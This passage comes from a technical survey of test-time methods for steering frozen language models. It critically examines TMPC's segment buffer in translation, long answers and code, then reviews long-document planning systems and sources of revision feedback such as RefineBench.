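| 1 | "To live on wholeheartedly!" | Yes | The same words |
| 2 | He wasn't arrogant, but having come, he had to do his best to resist | No | He wasn't a fool who didn't know his limits, and Lü Shu must have been confident of retreating safely |
| 3 | Four sentences in which parts of the body "resonated" with one another | Yes | One sentence in which they "joined" |

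The program stores the translations of lines 1 and 3 and leaves the second position empty. The model then translates the whole passage again, using the stored text as context. The draft of line 2 omitted Lü Shu's name and turned his confidence into a struggle, and the new version corrects both errors.

The model kept only line 1 unchanged, although Wang and colleagues comment that it preserves the good segments while restructuring the weak one. It also rewrote line 3, and the result follows the four pairs in the Chinese more closely than the stored version did. So the buffer doesn't stop the model from changing a stored segment, and although the change was an improvement here, it could also make a segment worse.

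Real passages run to 20 or 30 sentences, and matching stored translations to them is harder. The model receives the Chinese text with stored translations in brackets after the sentences they are supposed to translate. In one prompt reproduced by Wang and colleagues, an English sentence about a blonde girl entering a room appears in the middle of a Chinese sentence about a table, two chairs and a cabinet. The instructions warn the model that the bracketed text may be incomplete or inconsistent. To limit the damage from mismatches, *Plan2Align* samples only six stored segments in the first round, seven in the second and eight in the third. It uses the whole buffer for the final translation.

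### What "hindsight" adds

Simple rules set TMPC's segment boundaries in all three tasks, although Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that it overcomes the need for fixed boundaries and discovers meaningful planning steps. A translation segment is three sentences, a long response is cut into thirds, and a program isn't cut. TMPC identifies in hindsight which segments scored well, but it doesn't learn where segments should begin and end.

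For long responses, this selection may be crude because the reward model in *Plan2Align* gives the whole response one score, which the program copies to every segment. Suppose a response scores 4.5 because two strong sections outweigh a mistake in the third. With a threshold of 4, the program stores all three sections, including the one with the mistake. If another response has an excellent opening but scores 3.8 overall, the program stores none of it. Translation avoids this problem because the reward model can compare each segment with its source sentences.

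The worked example for long responses is similar. The prompt is a question about the first Renaissance fair, and all three drafts place it in Agoura Hills, California, in 1963. Every segment of every draft goes into the buffer, including the empty third segment of the shortest draft. The program then samples three segments, two of which begin with the same sentence, and the model combines them into a new answer.

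The shortest draft answered the question in 47 words. The new answer takes 138, and its last two sentences are about how popular and influential the fair became. It also repeats the location given in the drafts. Histories of the fair usually place the 1963 event in North Hollywood and have it moving to Agoura a few years later. If these histories are right, the buffer carried forward an error that all the drafts shared, and nothing in the loop could have revealed it.

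### How much of the control theory remains

In ordinary MPC, the controller carries out the first part of its best plan and then plans again from the new state. TMPC never carries anything out. Each round samples complete responses

$$y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(K)} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_0, \mathcal{B}_t),$$

where $s_0$ is the original prompt and $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the buffer at that point. The state stays at $s_0$ and the horizon always covers the whole response. Only the buffer changes between rounds.

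Wang and colleagues describe a different procedure on their project page, in which TMPC samples short rollouts from the text so far and regenerates "the next segment". That would be much closer to MPC, but it would also commit the model to its early segments. In the published algorithm, the model can still correct the first sentence in the last round. This is probably the better design for prose, since writers don't have to commit early, but the model has to write the full text again for every candidate.

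Wang and colleagues present TMPC as an adaptation of MPPI, which averages the actions of several plans and gives more weight to plans with higher rewards. The most convincing part of the analogy is that TMPC also combines several rollouts. However, TMPC uses the scores only to choose which segments enter the buffer and stay there. The language model combines the segments without numerical weights. In this respect TMPC is more like a genetic algorithm, a search method that builds new candidates from parts of successful ones.

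They also argue that TMPC avoids both the long chain of decisions in token-level steering and the enormous space of possible responses in iterative refinement. Since the model still writes whole responses, the space is as large as before. What the buffer can do is make good responses more likely. In the earlier example of a ten-part text, with an 80 per cent chance of getting each part right, only about one response in nine is entirely right. If the buffer holds correct versions of nine parts and the model reproduces each with a probability of 98 per cent, the chance of an entirely correct response rises to

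$$0.98^9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.67.$$

This depends on a scorer that can identify a correct part and a model that copies it accurately. Translation comes closest to having such a scorer.

### Results in translation

All three experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the frozen model. The translation test came from the 2024 literary track of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Wang and colleagues split Chinese texts into passages of up to 1,024 tokens and had the model translate them into English, German and Russian.

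The main measure is a version of COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. COMET works on sentences, so Wang and colleagues adapted it for long passages in *Plan2Align*. A program splits the translation into sentences, aligns them with the source, and uses COMET to score overlapping windows of three sentences. A window scores zero if it has no counterpart in the other text because the translator skipped or invented something.

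TMPC scored 94.62 on Chinese-to-English translation, and Best-of-60 scored 90.97. Best-of-60 wrote about six times as many complete translations, so extra sampling alone can't explain TMPC's lead.

An experiment in *Plan2Align* helps to show where such a lead comes from. It compares the method with "vanilla MPC", which has no segments or buffer. That program samples several rewrites, gives the best one back to the model for another round, and finally returns the version with the highest reward. Despite its name, it is a plain refinement loop. The table lists the COMET-based scores for Chinese to English and the percentage of windows without a counterpart:

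| Rounds | Plan2Align | Unmatched (%) | Vanilla MPC | Unmatched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.28 | 0.32 | 89.79 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 93.82 | 0.52 | 88.00 | 6.42 |
| 3 | 94.13 | 0.20 | 83.92 | 10.70 |
| 4 | 93.95 | 0.38 | 84.66 | 9.93 |
| 5 | 93.97 | 0.35 | 84.93 | 9.68 |

Since unmatched windows score zero, dividing each score by the matched share gives the average for the text that did align. This average is about 94.0 in every round for vanilla MPC, while for Plan2Align it is 93.6 in the first round and 94.3 after that. The two methods therefore translated the aligned text almost equally well, and nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from text that vanilla MPC left out or added.

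This makes sense because the prompt sets the stored translations beside the source sentences, which makes a missing sentence easy to spot. The same omission may go undetected when a model rewrites its own English draft. The difference between TMPC and best-of-60 could have the same cause. If so, the buffer mainly helps long translations by making them more complete, which is a real improvement but a narrower one than better translation in general.

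The vanilla results also reveal a weakness in the reward model. The program returns the version with the highest reward, so extra rounds shouldn't lower the reward. Yet between one round and three, the COMET-based score fell by almost six points and the unmatched share more than doubled. The reward model seems to have given higher rewards to translations with missing or invented text. Wang and colleagues blame the frozen model, which they say has trouble extracting useful context from earlier drafts. Even if that is why the faulty versions appeared, it doesn't explain why the program chose them.

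The training data probably explains this. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o translate 2,000 passages per language, and used MetricX-24, an automatic metric from Google, to pick the best and worst of each set of three translations. The reward model was trained on these pairs and matched 88.53 per cent of the labels held back for validation. But in their own tests, MetricX-24 was not very sensitive to omitted or added sentences. On its scale of 0 (best) to 25 (worst), it gave 8.47 to a German output from ARGS that repeated phrases until it reached the token limit.

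Because of these faults, the TMPC paper switched to the COMET-based measure for evaluation, and checked it by deleting a tenth of the sentences from reference translations. The average score fell from 77.07 to 74.97, close to the drop when the correct alignment was known. So the evaluation can detect omissions that the reward model was poorly trained to avoid. Using a separate measure also means that TMPC's translation scores don't come from the scorer that guided the search, which makes the translation experiment the most convincing of the three.

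### German and Russian

TPO scored higher than TMPC and the other test-time methods for Russian, and fine-tuning did better than TMPC for German. Wang and colleagues claim in their conference slides that TMPC outperforms training methods such as supervised fine-tuning and DPO in translation and matches GPT-4o from Chinese to English. The German results show that the first claim does not hold for every language.

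The preference data may explain why English was easier. Of the three translations of each passage, MetricX-24 ranked Llama's first in 310 of 2,000 cases for English, 82 of 1,995 for German, and 32 of 1,839 for Russian. GPT-4o came first in more than 90 per cent of the German and Russian cases. Despite the metric's faults, these figures suggest that the frozen model seldom writes the kind of German or Russian that the reward model learned to prefer, which leaves few good segments for the buffer to store.

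Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which training can help overcome. When they applied Plan2Align to the fine-tuned model, its German improved further, so the two approaches can be used together.

The fine-tuned models compared with TMPC received only light training, using adapters and a single pass over the same few thousand preference pairs. More training might improve their results. These models also produced each answer in one attempt, and a fairer comparison would let them choose from ten attempts.

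### Results for long responses

For open-ended answers, Wang and colleagues chose 1,024 test prompts from HH-RLHF whose preferred answers were closest to 1,024 tokens long. They trained a reward model on 6,000 similar pairs of answers, and it picked the preferred answer in 83.78 per cent of validation cases.

TMPC's average reward was 4.359 after one round, 4.533 after two and 4.595 after three. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the total gain of 0.236 means that an annotator would have about a 56 per cent chance of preferring the third-round answer to the first-round one. The chance of preferring the third-round answer to the second-round one is only 51.5 per cent.

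Even that gain may not come from the buffer, because the program has more responses to choose from after each round. Under the published algorithm, it chooses from four after one round, seven after two and ten after three. If the scores of independent answers to a prompt had a standard deviation of 0.5, going from the best of four to the best of seven would raise the average score by 0.16, and going to the best of ten would add another 0.09. The observed gains are 0.17 and 0.06, so plain sampling could produce a similar curve unless the standard deviation was much smaller than 0.5.

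Wang and colleagues report that TMPC's average reward stayed above that of other test-time methods even when they changed its buffer and segment sizes. But the reward model used to calculate that average also guided TMPC's search. This favours TMPC over the DPO model, which learned from preference pairs but didn't select its answers by that score. The problem is smaller in comparisons with methods that used the same reward model, though any fault in the reward model still benefits whichever method exploits it best.

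They therefore had GPT-4 compare TMPC's answers with those of the DPO model and with best-of-20. These comparisons are a better test of the buffer because GPT-4 wasn't used in the search and best-of-20 samples twice as many responses as TMPC writes. But like TPO's raw win rates, they could be skewed by length. One of TMPC's three instructions is to add more detail, and merging parts of several drafts tends to add material, as it did in the Renaissance fair example.

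### Changing the parts

Wang and colleagues used long responses to test how much each part of TMPC matters. They first varied the buffer size and the segment setting, doubling each from 3 to 6. The lowest average reward was 4.482, compared with 4.595 for the default. They describe the effect as less than 0.1, but the difference is 0.113. This is small in absolute terms, but almost half the combined gain from the second and third rounds.

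The segment setting apparently has little effect on long responses, which is also evidence that TMPC does not work by finding natural planning steps in them. If it did, cutting the text differently should matter a good deal. A small effect is what one would expect if all the segments of a response share its score.

Changing the threshold had little effect either. Lowering it from the usual 4 to 0 let weak segments into the buffer early on and slightly reduced the reward. The average answer scored above 4 after one round, so the usual threshold probably excludes little. Raising it to 5 left fewer segments to choose from and, as Wang and colleagues note, moved the method towards best-of-N. With an empty buffer, the model would answer the original prompt afresh each time.

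The accuracy of the reward model mattered more than the number of rounds. When a reward model that was right in 77.54 per cent of validation cases replaced one that was right in 83.78 per cent, the average reward fell to 4.332, below the 4.359 that the more accurate model achieved after a single round. If the original reward model still calculated the averages, this drop of about six percentage points in accuracy cancelled the whole benefit of the later rounds. Improving the reward model might therefore help more than adding rounds.

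Random noise did much less harm. When Wang and colleagues added noise with a variance of 1 to the scores, the effect was small. They credit the buffer, which gradually filters out poor segments. A weaker reward model is probably worse than a noisy one because its mistakes are systematic. Random errors tend to cancel over several selections, but if the reward model always overrates the same fault, the method will keep selecting segments that have it.

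Two further tests concern the method's main principles. In one, the program no longer selected segments in hindsight but discarded the oldest one instead of the worst, and the reward fell sharply. This shows that it matters which text the program keeps, but any sensible selection scheme would also beat discarding the oldest. In the other, Wang and colleagues cut the buffer to a single entry, which also lowered the reward. They didn't remove it altogether because that would have turned TMPC into best-of-N. That comparison is still worth making, because ten independent responses, scored by the same model, would show directly what the buffer adds.

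The sharp fall without ranking is hard to reconcile with the small effect of noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is about four times as large as the total gain from the later rounds, so it should badly disrupt the ranking unless candidates for the same prompt differ by much more than the noise. The fall may come from keeping recent segments regardless of quality, which lets a few very bad ones into the prompt.

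For Chinese-to-English translation, Wang and colleagues also reduced TMPC to ordinary refinement, with one segment and one buffer entry. This version didn't improve early on or with more rounds. The full method improved for three rounds and then declined slightly, as it had in *Plan2Align*. They attribute the decline in *Plan2Align* to an overfull prompt, in which stored segments with overlapping meanings make it harder for the model to extract relevant information.

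### Results in code

The code test used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with unit tests. TMPC solved 61 per cent of the problems, and TPO solved 48 per cent. The score is the number of tests a program passes, so it does not depend on a reward model.

The code version of TMPC doesn't use segments either. The program stores any solution that passes at least one test, and the next prompt contains one of the stored solutions, the number of tests it passed, and a request for a version that passes them all. The model always rewrites the whole solution, which Wang and colleagues say is more stable than patching fragments. That is reasonable for short functions, but rewriting the whole solution makes this version of TMPC a refinement loop with a store of earlier attempts.

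Their example shows that passing some of the tests can be a weak subgoal. The task is to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. The first solution checks whether the number is a square, and it passes one of three tests. A later one adds a second search and passes two. Wang and colleagues regard such passes as signs of promising structure. But a whole number is the difference of two squares unless it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so one line of code is enough, and the search for a square root isn't a step towards it. When the answer is yes or no, a program that nearly always answers "no" can also pass a test by luck.

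A bigger uncertainty is whether the same tests are used to guide the search and to grade the result. The paper describes no separate set of tests for grading, and the prompt includes an instruction to pass every test. If the tests are the same, 61 per cent is how often TMPC can find a program that passes known tests. That is useful to a programmer who has good tests, but it isn't the same as solving the problem in one attempt. A model with a 20 per cent chance of passing all the tests on each independent try would succeed 97 per cent of the time if it had sixteen tries and could use the tests to choose among them. The 13-point lead over TPO is therefore good evidence for the buffer only if TPO had the same access to the tests and a similar number of attempts.

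Shared tests also reward overfitting. Three tests can't cover every input, and a model that repeatedly tries to pass them may produce a function that works only on those inputs. Running the final programs on new tests would show how often this happened.

### Whether TPO was a fair rival

TPO was at a disadvantage in all these comparisons because Li and colleagues had already found Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct too weak for it. TMPC's lead in English translation and code therefore supports the claim that small models can reuse concrete text more easily than they can act on advice. Mo and colleagues suggested this as a reason for TSAN's success with the same model. The lead doesn't show that stored segments are better than written criticism in general.

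TPO's lead in Russian complicates even that claim. Llama's Russian is poor, so it may have produced little worth storing in the buffer, but criticism could still prompt it to try something different.

A fairer test would run both methods on a model that TPO was designed for, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with equal numbers of responses and the same scorer. The buffer might also help a larger model less. If the model rarely omits a sentence when translating a 25-sentence passage, TMPC loses what seems to be its main advantage in translation, at least until the passages become much longer.

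## Planning a long document before writing it

A written plan lets a frozen model decide the structure of a long document before writing it. The plan can be an outline, a list of claims or a word budget for each paragraph. The model writes the plan, and a program then includes it in the prompt for every part of the text. Scored lookahead covers only the next few segments, and TMPC rewrites the whole response for every candidate. A 200-word outline can cover a 10,000-word document and takes little work to change.

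### What goes wrong in one pass

A model that writes a long document in one pass often stops early. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, and none could write much more than 2,000. The cause seemed to be the length of the example answers used in training. When Bai and colleagues trained one model on examples of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, its longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words respectively. Best-of-N helps little here because it can only pick from what the model writes.

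Newer models write more but still miss the requested length. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked for 10,000-word stories and accepted anything within 20 per cent of that length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash managed this on 21 per cent of first attempts and GPT-5.6 Luna on 74 per cent. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) also found that models fell further short as the target grew, and that many models' output lengths were unstable. Its training-free change to decoding raised a base model's average output length by 148 per cent, so longer output doesn't require an outline.

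Contradictions are harder to prevent because each new part has to agree with all the earlier ones. A document with 10 parts has 45 pairs that could conflict, and one with 40 parts has 780. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Stories* that most contradictions in long stories concern facts and the order of events. Contradictions tend to appear around the middle of the story and in passages where the model's next token is hard to predict.

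Models also repeat themselves and forget requirements. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) connects forgotten details with the "lost in the middle" effect, in which a model gives less weight to information in the middle of its prompt. By the end, thousands of words of draft can draw the model's attention away from a requirement stated once at the start of the request.

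### Re3 and DOC

Two systems from 2022 set the pattern for planning stories. The first is Re3, which Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, built around GPT-3:

1. GPT-3 expands a short premise into a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline.
2. For each point it writes four passages. The prompt for each passage contains relevant character notes, the earlier outline points, a summary of recent events, the current point, and the preceding passage word for word.
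3. Two small trained models rank alternative versions of the passage, one by how well it follows the previous text and the other by its relevance to the outline.
4. The program keeps a table of facts about each character. If a new passage conflicts with the table, an editing model corrects the passage.

The stories were 2,000 to 2,500 words long, but GPT-3 could process only 1,024 tokens at a time in this set-up, so the outline and summaries had to replace the text that no longer fit.

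Crowd workers compared these stories with ones that GPT-3 wrote by continuing from its most recent text. They judged the plot coherent in 60.0 per cent of Re3's stories and 45.7 per cent of the others. Some of that lead could come from ranking several versions of each passage, so Yang and colleagues removed the plan and kept the ranking and editing. In that comparison, 46.7 per cent of the stories without a plan had a coherent plot, against 63.3 per cent of those with one, so ranking doesn't explain the whole gain. But removing the plan also meant removing the summaries and character notes from the prompt, so the test measures the combined effect of all three.

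*DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022), the successor to Re3, uses a much more detailed outline. The model divides each point into two to five smaller events, then divides those again, and lists the setting and characters for each. *DOC* also adds a small controller that steers the frozen writing model token by token towards the current event. The controller was trained partly on passages that start on topic and then switch to another part of the story, so that it could detect when a passage drifts after a good opening. Its influence starts at zero for each event and gradually increases until the passage covers the event. Too much influence made the text narrow and repetitive.

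DOC's stories averaged about 3,500 words. Human judges compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words and found 67.6 per cent of DOC's to be coherent, against 45.1 per cent of Re3's. Removing the detailed outline lowered the share of passages relevant to the main outline from 64.7 to 41.2 per cent, and switching off the controller lowered it from 73.5 to 52.0 per cent. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on coherence.

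In DOC, events in the outline didn't always happen in the story. Even with the controller, an annotator could find only 58.5 per cent of the smallest planned events in or next to the right passage, compared with 37.8 per cent without it. Current models follow instructions much better than the model that wrote DOC's stories, but a program still needs to check the text for each required point.

### AgentWrite

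AgentWrite uses only two prompts, with no trained controller or ranking model. The model uses the first to divide the request into paragraphs, giving each a main point and a length between 200 and 1,000 words. It uses the second, which contains the original request, the whole plan and everything written so far, to write one paragraph at a time. Bai and colleagues used this method to raise GPT-4o's maximum output length from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. They then fine-tuned other models on the outputs to write long texts in one pass, but that fine-tuning isn't test-time alignment.

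AgentWrite was tested on requests that specified a length. A formula scored the length of each text out of 100, so that a text half as long as requested got 50 and a text a third as long got 0. GPT-4o scored the quality and was told to ignore length.

| Length requested | Method | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000–4,000 words | One pass | 65.5 | 93.0 |
| | AgentWrite, in order | 77.3 | 90.2 |
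| | AgentWrite, in parallel | 79.2 | 85.6 |
| 4,000–20,000 words | One pass | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| | AgentWrite, in order | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| | AgentWrite, in parallel | 87.3 | 80.9 |

Planning largely solved the length problem for the longest texts without lowering quality, but for medium texts it improved length and lowered quality by nearly three points. Across all requests, GPT-4o scored the planned texts higher on breadth and depth and slightly lower on coherence and clarity. Bai and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes restated earlier paragraphs or added needless summaries, which is a risk when it writes each paragraph in a separate call. GPT-4o was judging its own writing, so the quality scores are less trustworthy than the length scores.

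### Writing the parts in order or in parallel

In the parallel version of AgentWrite, the model writes each paragraph from the same plan but without the other paragraphs in its prompt. The longest texts scored 80.9 for quality, lower than when the model writes them in one pass. Both versions use the same plan and the same number of calls, so the difference comes from leaving out the other paragraphs. The plan gives only a main point and a word count for each paragraph, so the prompt lacks the examples, terms and figures that the other paragraphs contain.

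Writing in order is slower because the parts can't be written at the same time. The model also has to reread the earlier text for each new part. For 20 parts of 500 words each, the prompts would contain 95,000 words of earlier text in total, although providers often charge much less for input they have already processed.

Parallel writing makes sense when the parts are independent, such as entries in a directory. It can also work for a report if the plan fixes the shared facts in advance. In *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing from private documents, a planner gives every section its own search query before any writing begins. This separates searching for evidence from planning the whole document, but it doesn't make one section's conclusions available when another is written. A sensible compromise is to record which parts depend on which, and write only the dependent parts in order.

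### Planning during the writing

WriteHERE keeps such a record and also puts off some of the planning until the writing has begun. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outlining*, object that a writer who discovers something halfway through can't act on it if the outline is already fixed. Their program divides the work into three types of task: looking things up, working things out, and writing. It then repeats these steps:

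1. It takes the unfinished task nearest the top of the plan whose prerequisites are complete.
2. If the task is small enough, the model carries it out immediately, and the program stores the result for the tasks that depend on it.
3. If not, the model divides it into smaller tasks, gives each a type, and lists what each depends on.

In one example, the model writes a 5,000-word story about a couple in a snowbound cabin. It first designs the characters, setting and plot, then divides the story into parts of 1,200, 1,500, 1,300, 500 and 500 words. Later it divides the second part into a dinner, a conversation and a bedtime scene of 500 words each, and plans each scene before writing it. The model can therefore use finished text when planning the lower levels. The upper levels are less flexible because the published algorithm can divide tasks but has no step for withdrawing them.

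Xiong and colleagues compared 2,000-word stories, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge and GPT-4o as the writer in one set of tests. They converted the judgements into strength scores, in which the ratio of two scores gives the odds that one method beats the other, leaving out ties:

| Method | Overall strength |
|---|---|
| WriteHERE | 2.14 |
| WriteHERE with the whole plan made at the start | 1.10 |
| Agents' Room, an earlier system with a fixed plan | 0.87 |
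| WriteHERE without task types | 0.72 |
| One pass | 0.27 |

By these scores, planning during the writing would beat planning everything first in about 66 per cent of comparisons that don't end in a tie. WriteHERE's lead over Agents' Room also grew when the requested length was 4,000 or 8,000 words.

These tests didn't give each method the same amount of computation, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that repeated planning needs more. However, the version without task types also divides tasks repeatedly and scored below the fixed plan, so extra planning calls alone are unlikely to explain the result. The types probably help because they make the model work out what should happen in a scene before writing it.

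WriteHERE was also tested on research reports, with OpenAI's o1-preview as judge. With GPT-4o as the writer, adding the planning method to the same search system raised the depth score from 3.74 to 4.79 out of 5. Relevance was already high without planning and rose only from 4.83 to 4.93.

### Revising a research report as evidence comes in

A report depends on facts that the model may not know when it makes the plan. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, address this by having the model write a full draft early and use its gaps to decide what to look up:

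1. The model makes a research plan and writes a first draft from what it already knows.
2. It compares the draft with the plan and earlier findings, and writes a search question about something missing or doubtful.
3. A search system finds documents and summarises an answer.
4. The model revises the draft to add the new information or correct what was there.
5. After at most 20 rounds of steps 2 to 4, it writes the final report from the plan, the findings and the revisions.

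The name comes from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with noise and removing a little at a time. Here, "noise" means mistakes and omissions in the draft. The comparison is loose, since a revision can also add mistakes. The research plan stays fixed throughout the loop while the draft is revised.

Gemini-2.5-pro wrote the reports, and Gemini-1.5-pro judged them against reports from OpenAI Deep Research, a commercial service. Han and colleagues chose this judge after checking its preferences against people's on 200 reports. Their system won 69.1 per cent of comparisons on general research questions and 74.5 per cent on business questions. These results are only weak evidence about planning, because the two systems were complete products from 2025 with different underlying models.

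The tests of separate parts are more useful. The basic system, which plans, searches and writes the report only at the end, won 39.4 per cent of the general comparisons. Han and colleagues then had the model produce several versions of each intermediate result, criticise and revise them, and merge the best material, which raised the win rate to 60.9 per cent. Adding the evolving draft raised it to 69.1 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from doing each step more thoroughly, which largely means using more computation.

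The draft itself also helped. With a draft, the system did 4.2 percentage points better after nine rounds of searching than it did without one after twenty. Han and colleagues explain that the draft helps the model ask about new things instead of repeating earlier searches. But each round with a draft also includes a revision, so nine rounds don't necessarily take less computation than twenty without a draft.

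### Keeping track of what the text has established

An outline made before the writing can't contain details that the model invents along the way. If a character loses a key in chapter 3, the model has to know this in chapter 30. Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, therefore keeps the outline fixed but updates a separate record after every chapter. The record has three parts:

- the current situation of each character, including location, goals, knowledge and possessions
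- past events that could matter later and aren't in the outline
- promises the story still has to keep, such as an unanswered question or a planted clue

The prompt for the next chapter contains the request, the outline and this record, but not the earlier chapters. The model can search or reread earlier chapters when it needs the exact wording, and it can correct factual errors in them. The program rejects any chapter that is more than 20 per cent longer or shorter than its target length.

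Wan and Chen tested stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The main comparison was with a system that used the same outlines but kept its memory as a summary, which the model rewrote after every chapter. The two cost about the same to run, at $1.32 and $1.39 for a 100,000-word story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, looked for contradictions in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story. The table gives the number it found per 10,000 words:

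| Story length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

This comparison most clearly separates the effect of memory from those of planning and computation, because the outlines were identical and the amounts of computation similar. The record made no difference to Luna at 10,000 words, where a summary could still hold most of what mattered, but the record helped more as the stories got longer. In another test on 20,000-word stories, removing the record raised the rate from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing the tools for searching, rereading and correcting raised it to 9.8.

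The outline itself improved consistency less than one might expect. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 10,000-word stories in one pass, the rate was 9.3. Adding an outline and a summary cost about nine times as much and gave almost the same rate. For Luna, the outline and summary lowered the rate from 8.0 to 6.7. Spending more did not guarantee consistency either. DOME, which changes its outline as it writes and keeps a large database of story facts, made about 3,500 model calls per story and had the highest rate, 16.8.

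No human readers checked these counts, and the judge is from the same model family as one of the writers. *ConWriter* (2026) points out that rates like these should also be read alongside story length, because a story that stops early can look more consistent than it would have at full length. The length limits in Wan and Chen's tests largely remove that problem.

### A contradiction in the third part

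Suppose a residents' group asks for a 2,000-word proposal for a tool library, where people borrow drills and ladders as they would books. It has to cover five points: who can join, which tools to buy, how to meet the running costs, how to keep borrowers safe, and what to do in the first three months. The model makes this outline, with invented figures:

| Part | Claim | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joining | Any adult resident can join free | 300 |
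| 2. Tools | A donation of £3,000 buys the first 60 tools | 450 |
| 3. Running costs | Rent and insurance cost £1,200 a year | 500 |
| 4. Safety | Volunteers check every tool on its return | 400 |
| 5. First three months | The library opens on Saturdays from April | 350 |

The first two parts follow the outline. In the third, the model writes that 60 members paying £20 a year will cover the £1,200. A checker compares this with the first part and finds the contradiction.

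If the group's request mentioned a council grant for rent and insurance, a local repair is enough. The model only has to replace the sentence about fees with one about the grant.

If there is no grant, the outline is at fault because it includes a cost but no income to cover it. Deleting the fee from the third part would satisfy a checker that looks only for contradictions, but the library still couldn't pay its rent. The model needs to change the outline so that membership costs £20 and the plan for the first three months includes finding 60 members. It then rewrites the first part, keeps the second and third, and writes the last two from the new outline. This means rewriting 300 words, compared with 650 if the program had checked only the finished document, because the fifth part would then need rewriting too.

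If the group had insisted on free membership, the fee would break that requirement, and the new plan would need another source of income. The program should therefore store the user's requirements separately from the model's decisions, and let the model change only its decisions.

Trying a repair before replanning often saves computation. If the repair and its check take a tenth as much computation as replanning, trying the repair first uses less on average as long as it works more than one time in ten. But this assumes that the checker can recognise a failed repair, which it fails to do when the rent is left unpaid.

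Another reason for caution is that removing Re3's editing step made no significant difference to the human ratings. The step often missed contradictions, and the editing model could fix an isolated detail but struggled with larger changes and sometimes made unwanted ones. NSTAgent limits the risk of unwanted changes by having the model specify the exact words to replace and forbidding changes of style. Its outline is fixed, however, so it could make the repair about the grant but couldn't add the new fee to the plan.

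### Fixed and revisable plans

The main objection to a fixed plan is that its mistakes spread. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) argues that early errors cause more errors later, and that a rigid outline makes complicated revisions difficult. Yang and colleagues saw this in DOC, where occasional mistakes in the outline were particularly damaging to the story.

A fixed plan can also correct a draft that departs from it. In one Re3 story, the man who was supposed to fall in love with the heroine first appeared as her friend's partner. The outline remained in the prompt, and later passages returned to the intended plot. If the model had been able to change the plan to match the draft, it might have kept the mistake. *GEIS* (2026), a system for writing articles, treats the outline as a "structural contract" for a similar reason, and checks the draft for structure, factual consistency and suitability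 for its readers.

WriteHERE's results favour planning during the writing, while NSTAgent kept contradictions fairly steady up to 100,000 words with a fixed outline. These findings are compatible because both systems settle the main structure early and add detail as they go, WriteHERE to the plan and NSTAgent to the record. Neither test shows that a model should often change the main structure. DOME changed its outline and did poorly, but it differed from the other systems in many other ways, so its result doesn't show that a model should avoid such changes.

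A better outline may also improve the finished text less than expected. Song compared seven ways of making outlines and found that none was best at every length. The ranking of the outlines only moderately matched the ranking of the finished texts. This is weak evidence, because the systems extracted outlines from existing texts instead of planning new ones, one model did both the writing and the judging, and Song tested the finished writing on only a few samples.

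## Choosing the source of feedback

A revision loop needs information about what is wrong with the draft. This information can come from the frozen model itself, a stronger model, a checklist, a comparison with a source document, or automated tests.

Suppose a model summarises a council report on replacing a footbridge. The summary gives the length of the work as 18 months instead of 8 and leaves out the cost of £4 million. Correcting it takes three abilities:

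- *finding the fault*, which means detecting that the duration is wrong and the cost is missing
- *knowing the remedy*, which is 8 months and £4 million
- *carrying it out without damage*, which means changing those two facts and keeping the sentences that were already right

In self-refinement, one model needs all three. Guided refinement supplies the first from outside and sometimes the second:

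| Source of feedback | Faults it can reveal | Help with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own criticism | Those the model detects on rereading | What the model already knows |
| A stronger model | Usually more of them | Often a specific correction |
| A checklist | Failures to meet a listed requirement | Whatever the item gives away |
| Questions checked against a source | Missing facts and facts that differ | The source's answer |
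| Executable tests | Failures on the inputs tested | An error message or a wrong output |

### RefineBench

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares self-refinement with guided refinement on 1,000 problems in 11 domains. The problems include law essays from the California bar exam, humanities essays from South Korean universities, mathematics, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. GPT-4.1 grades each answer using a checklist specific to the problem, with an average of 9.9 yes-or-no questions. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers corrected it. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 checklist items and found 96.1 per cent appropriate.

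The researchers gave 34 models up to five turns each, counting the first answer. In self-refinement, the model received no feedback and could either improve its answer or stop. In guided refinement, the prompt listed the checklist items that the last answer had failed. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item, so an answer with an 89 per cent chance of satisfying each of ten independent items would pass only 31 per cent of the time.

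The table gives the percentage of answers that passed:

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, told what it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
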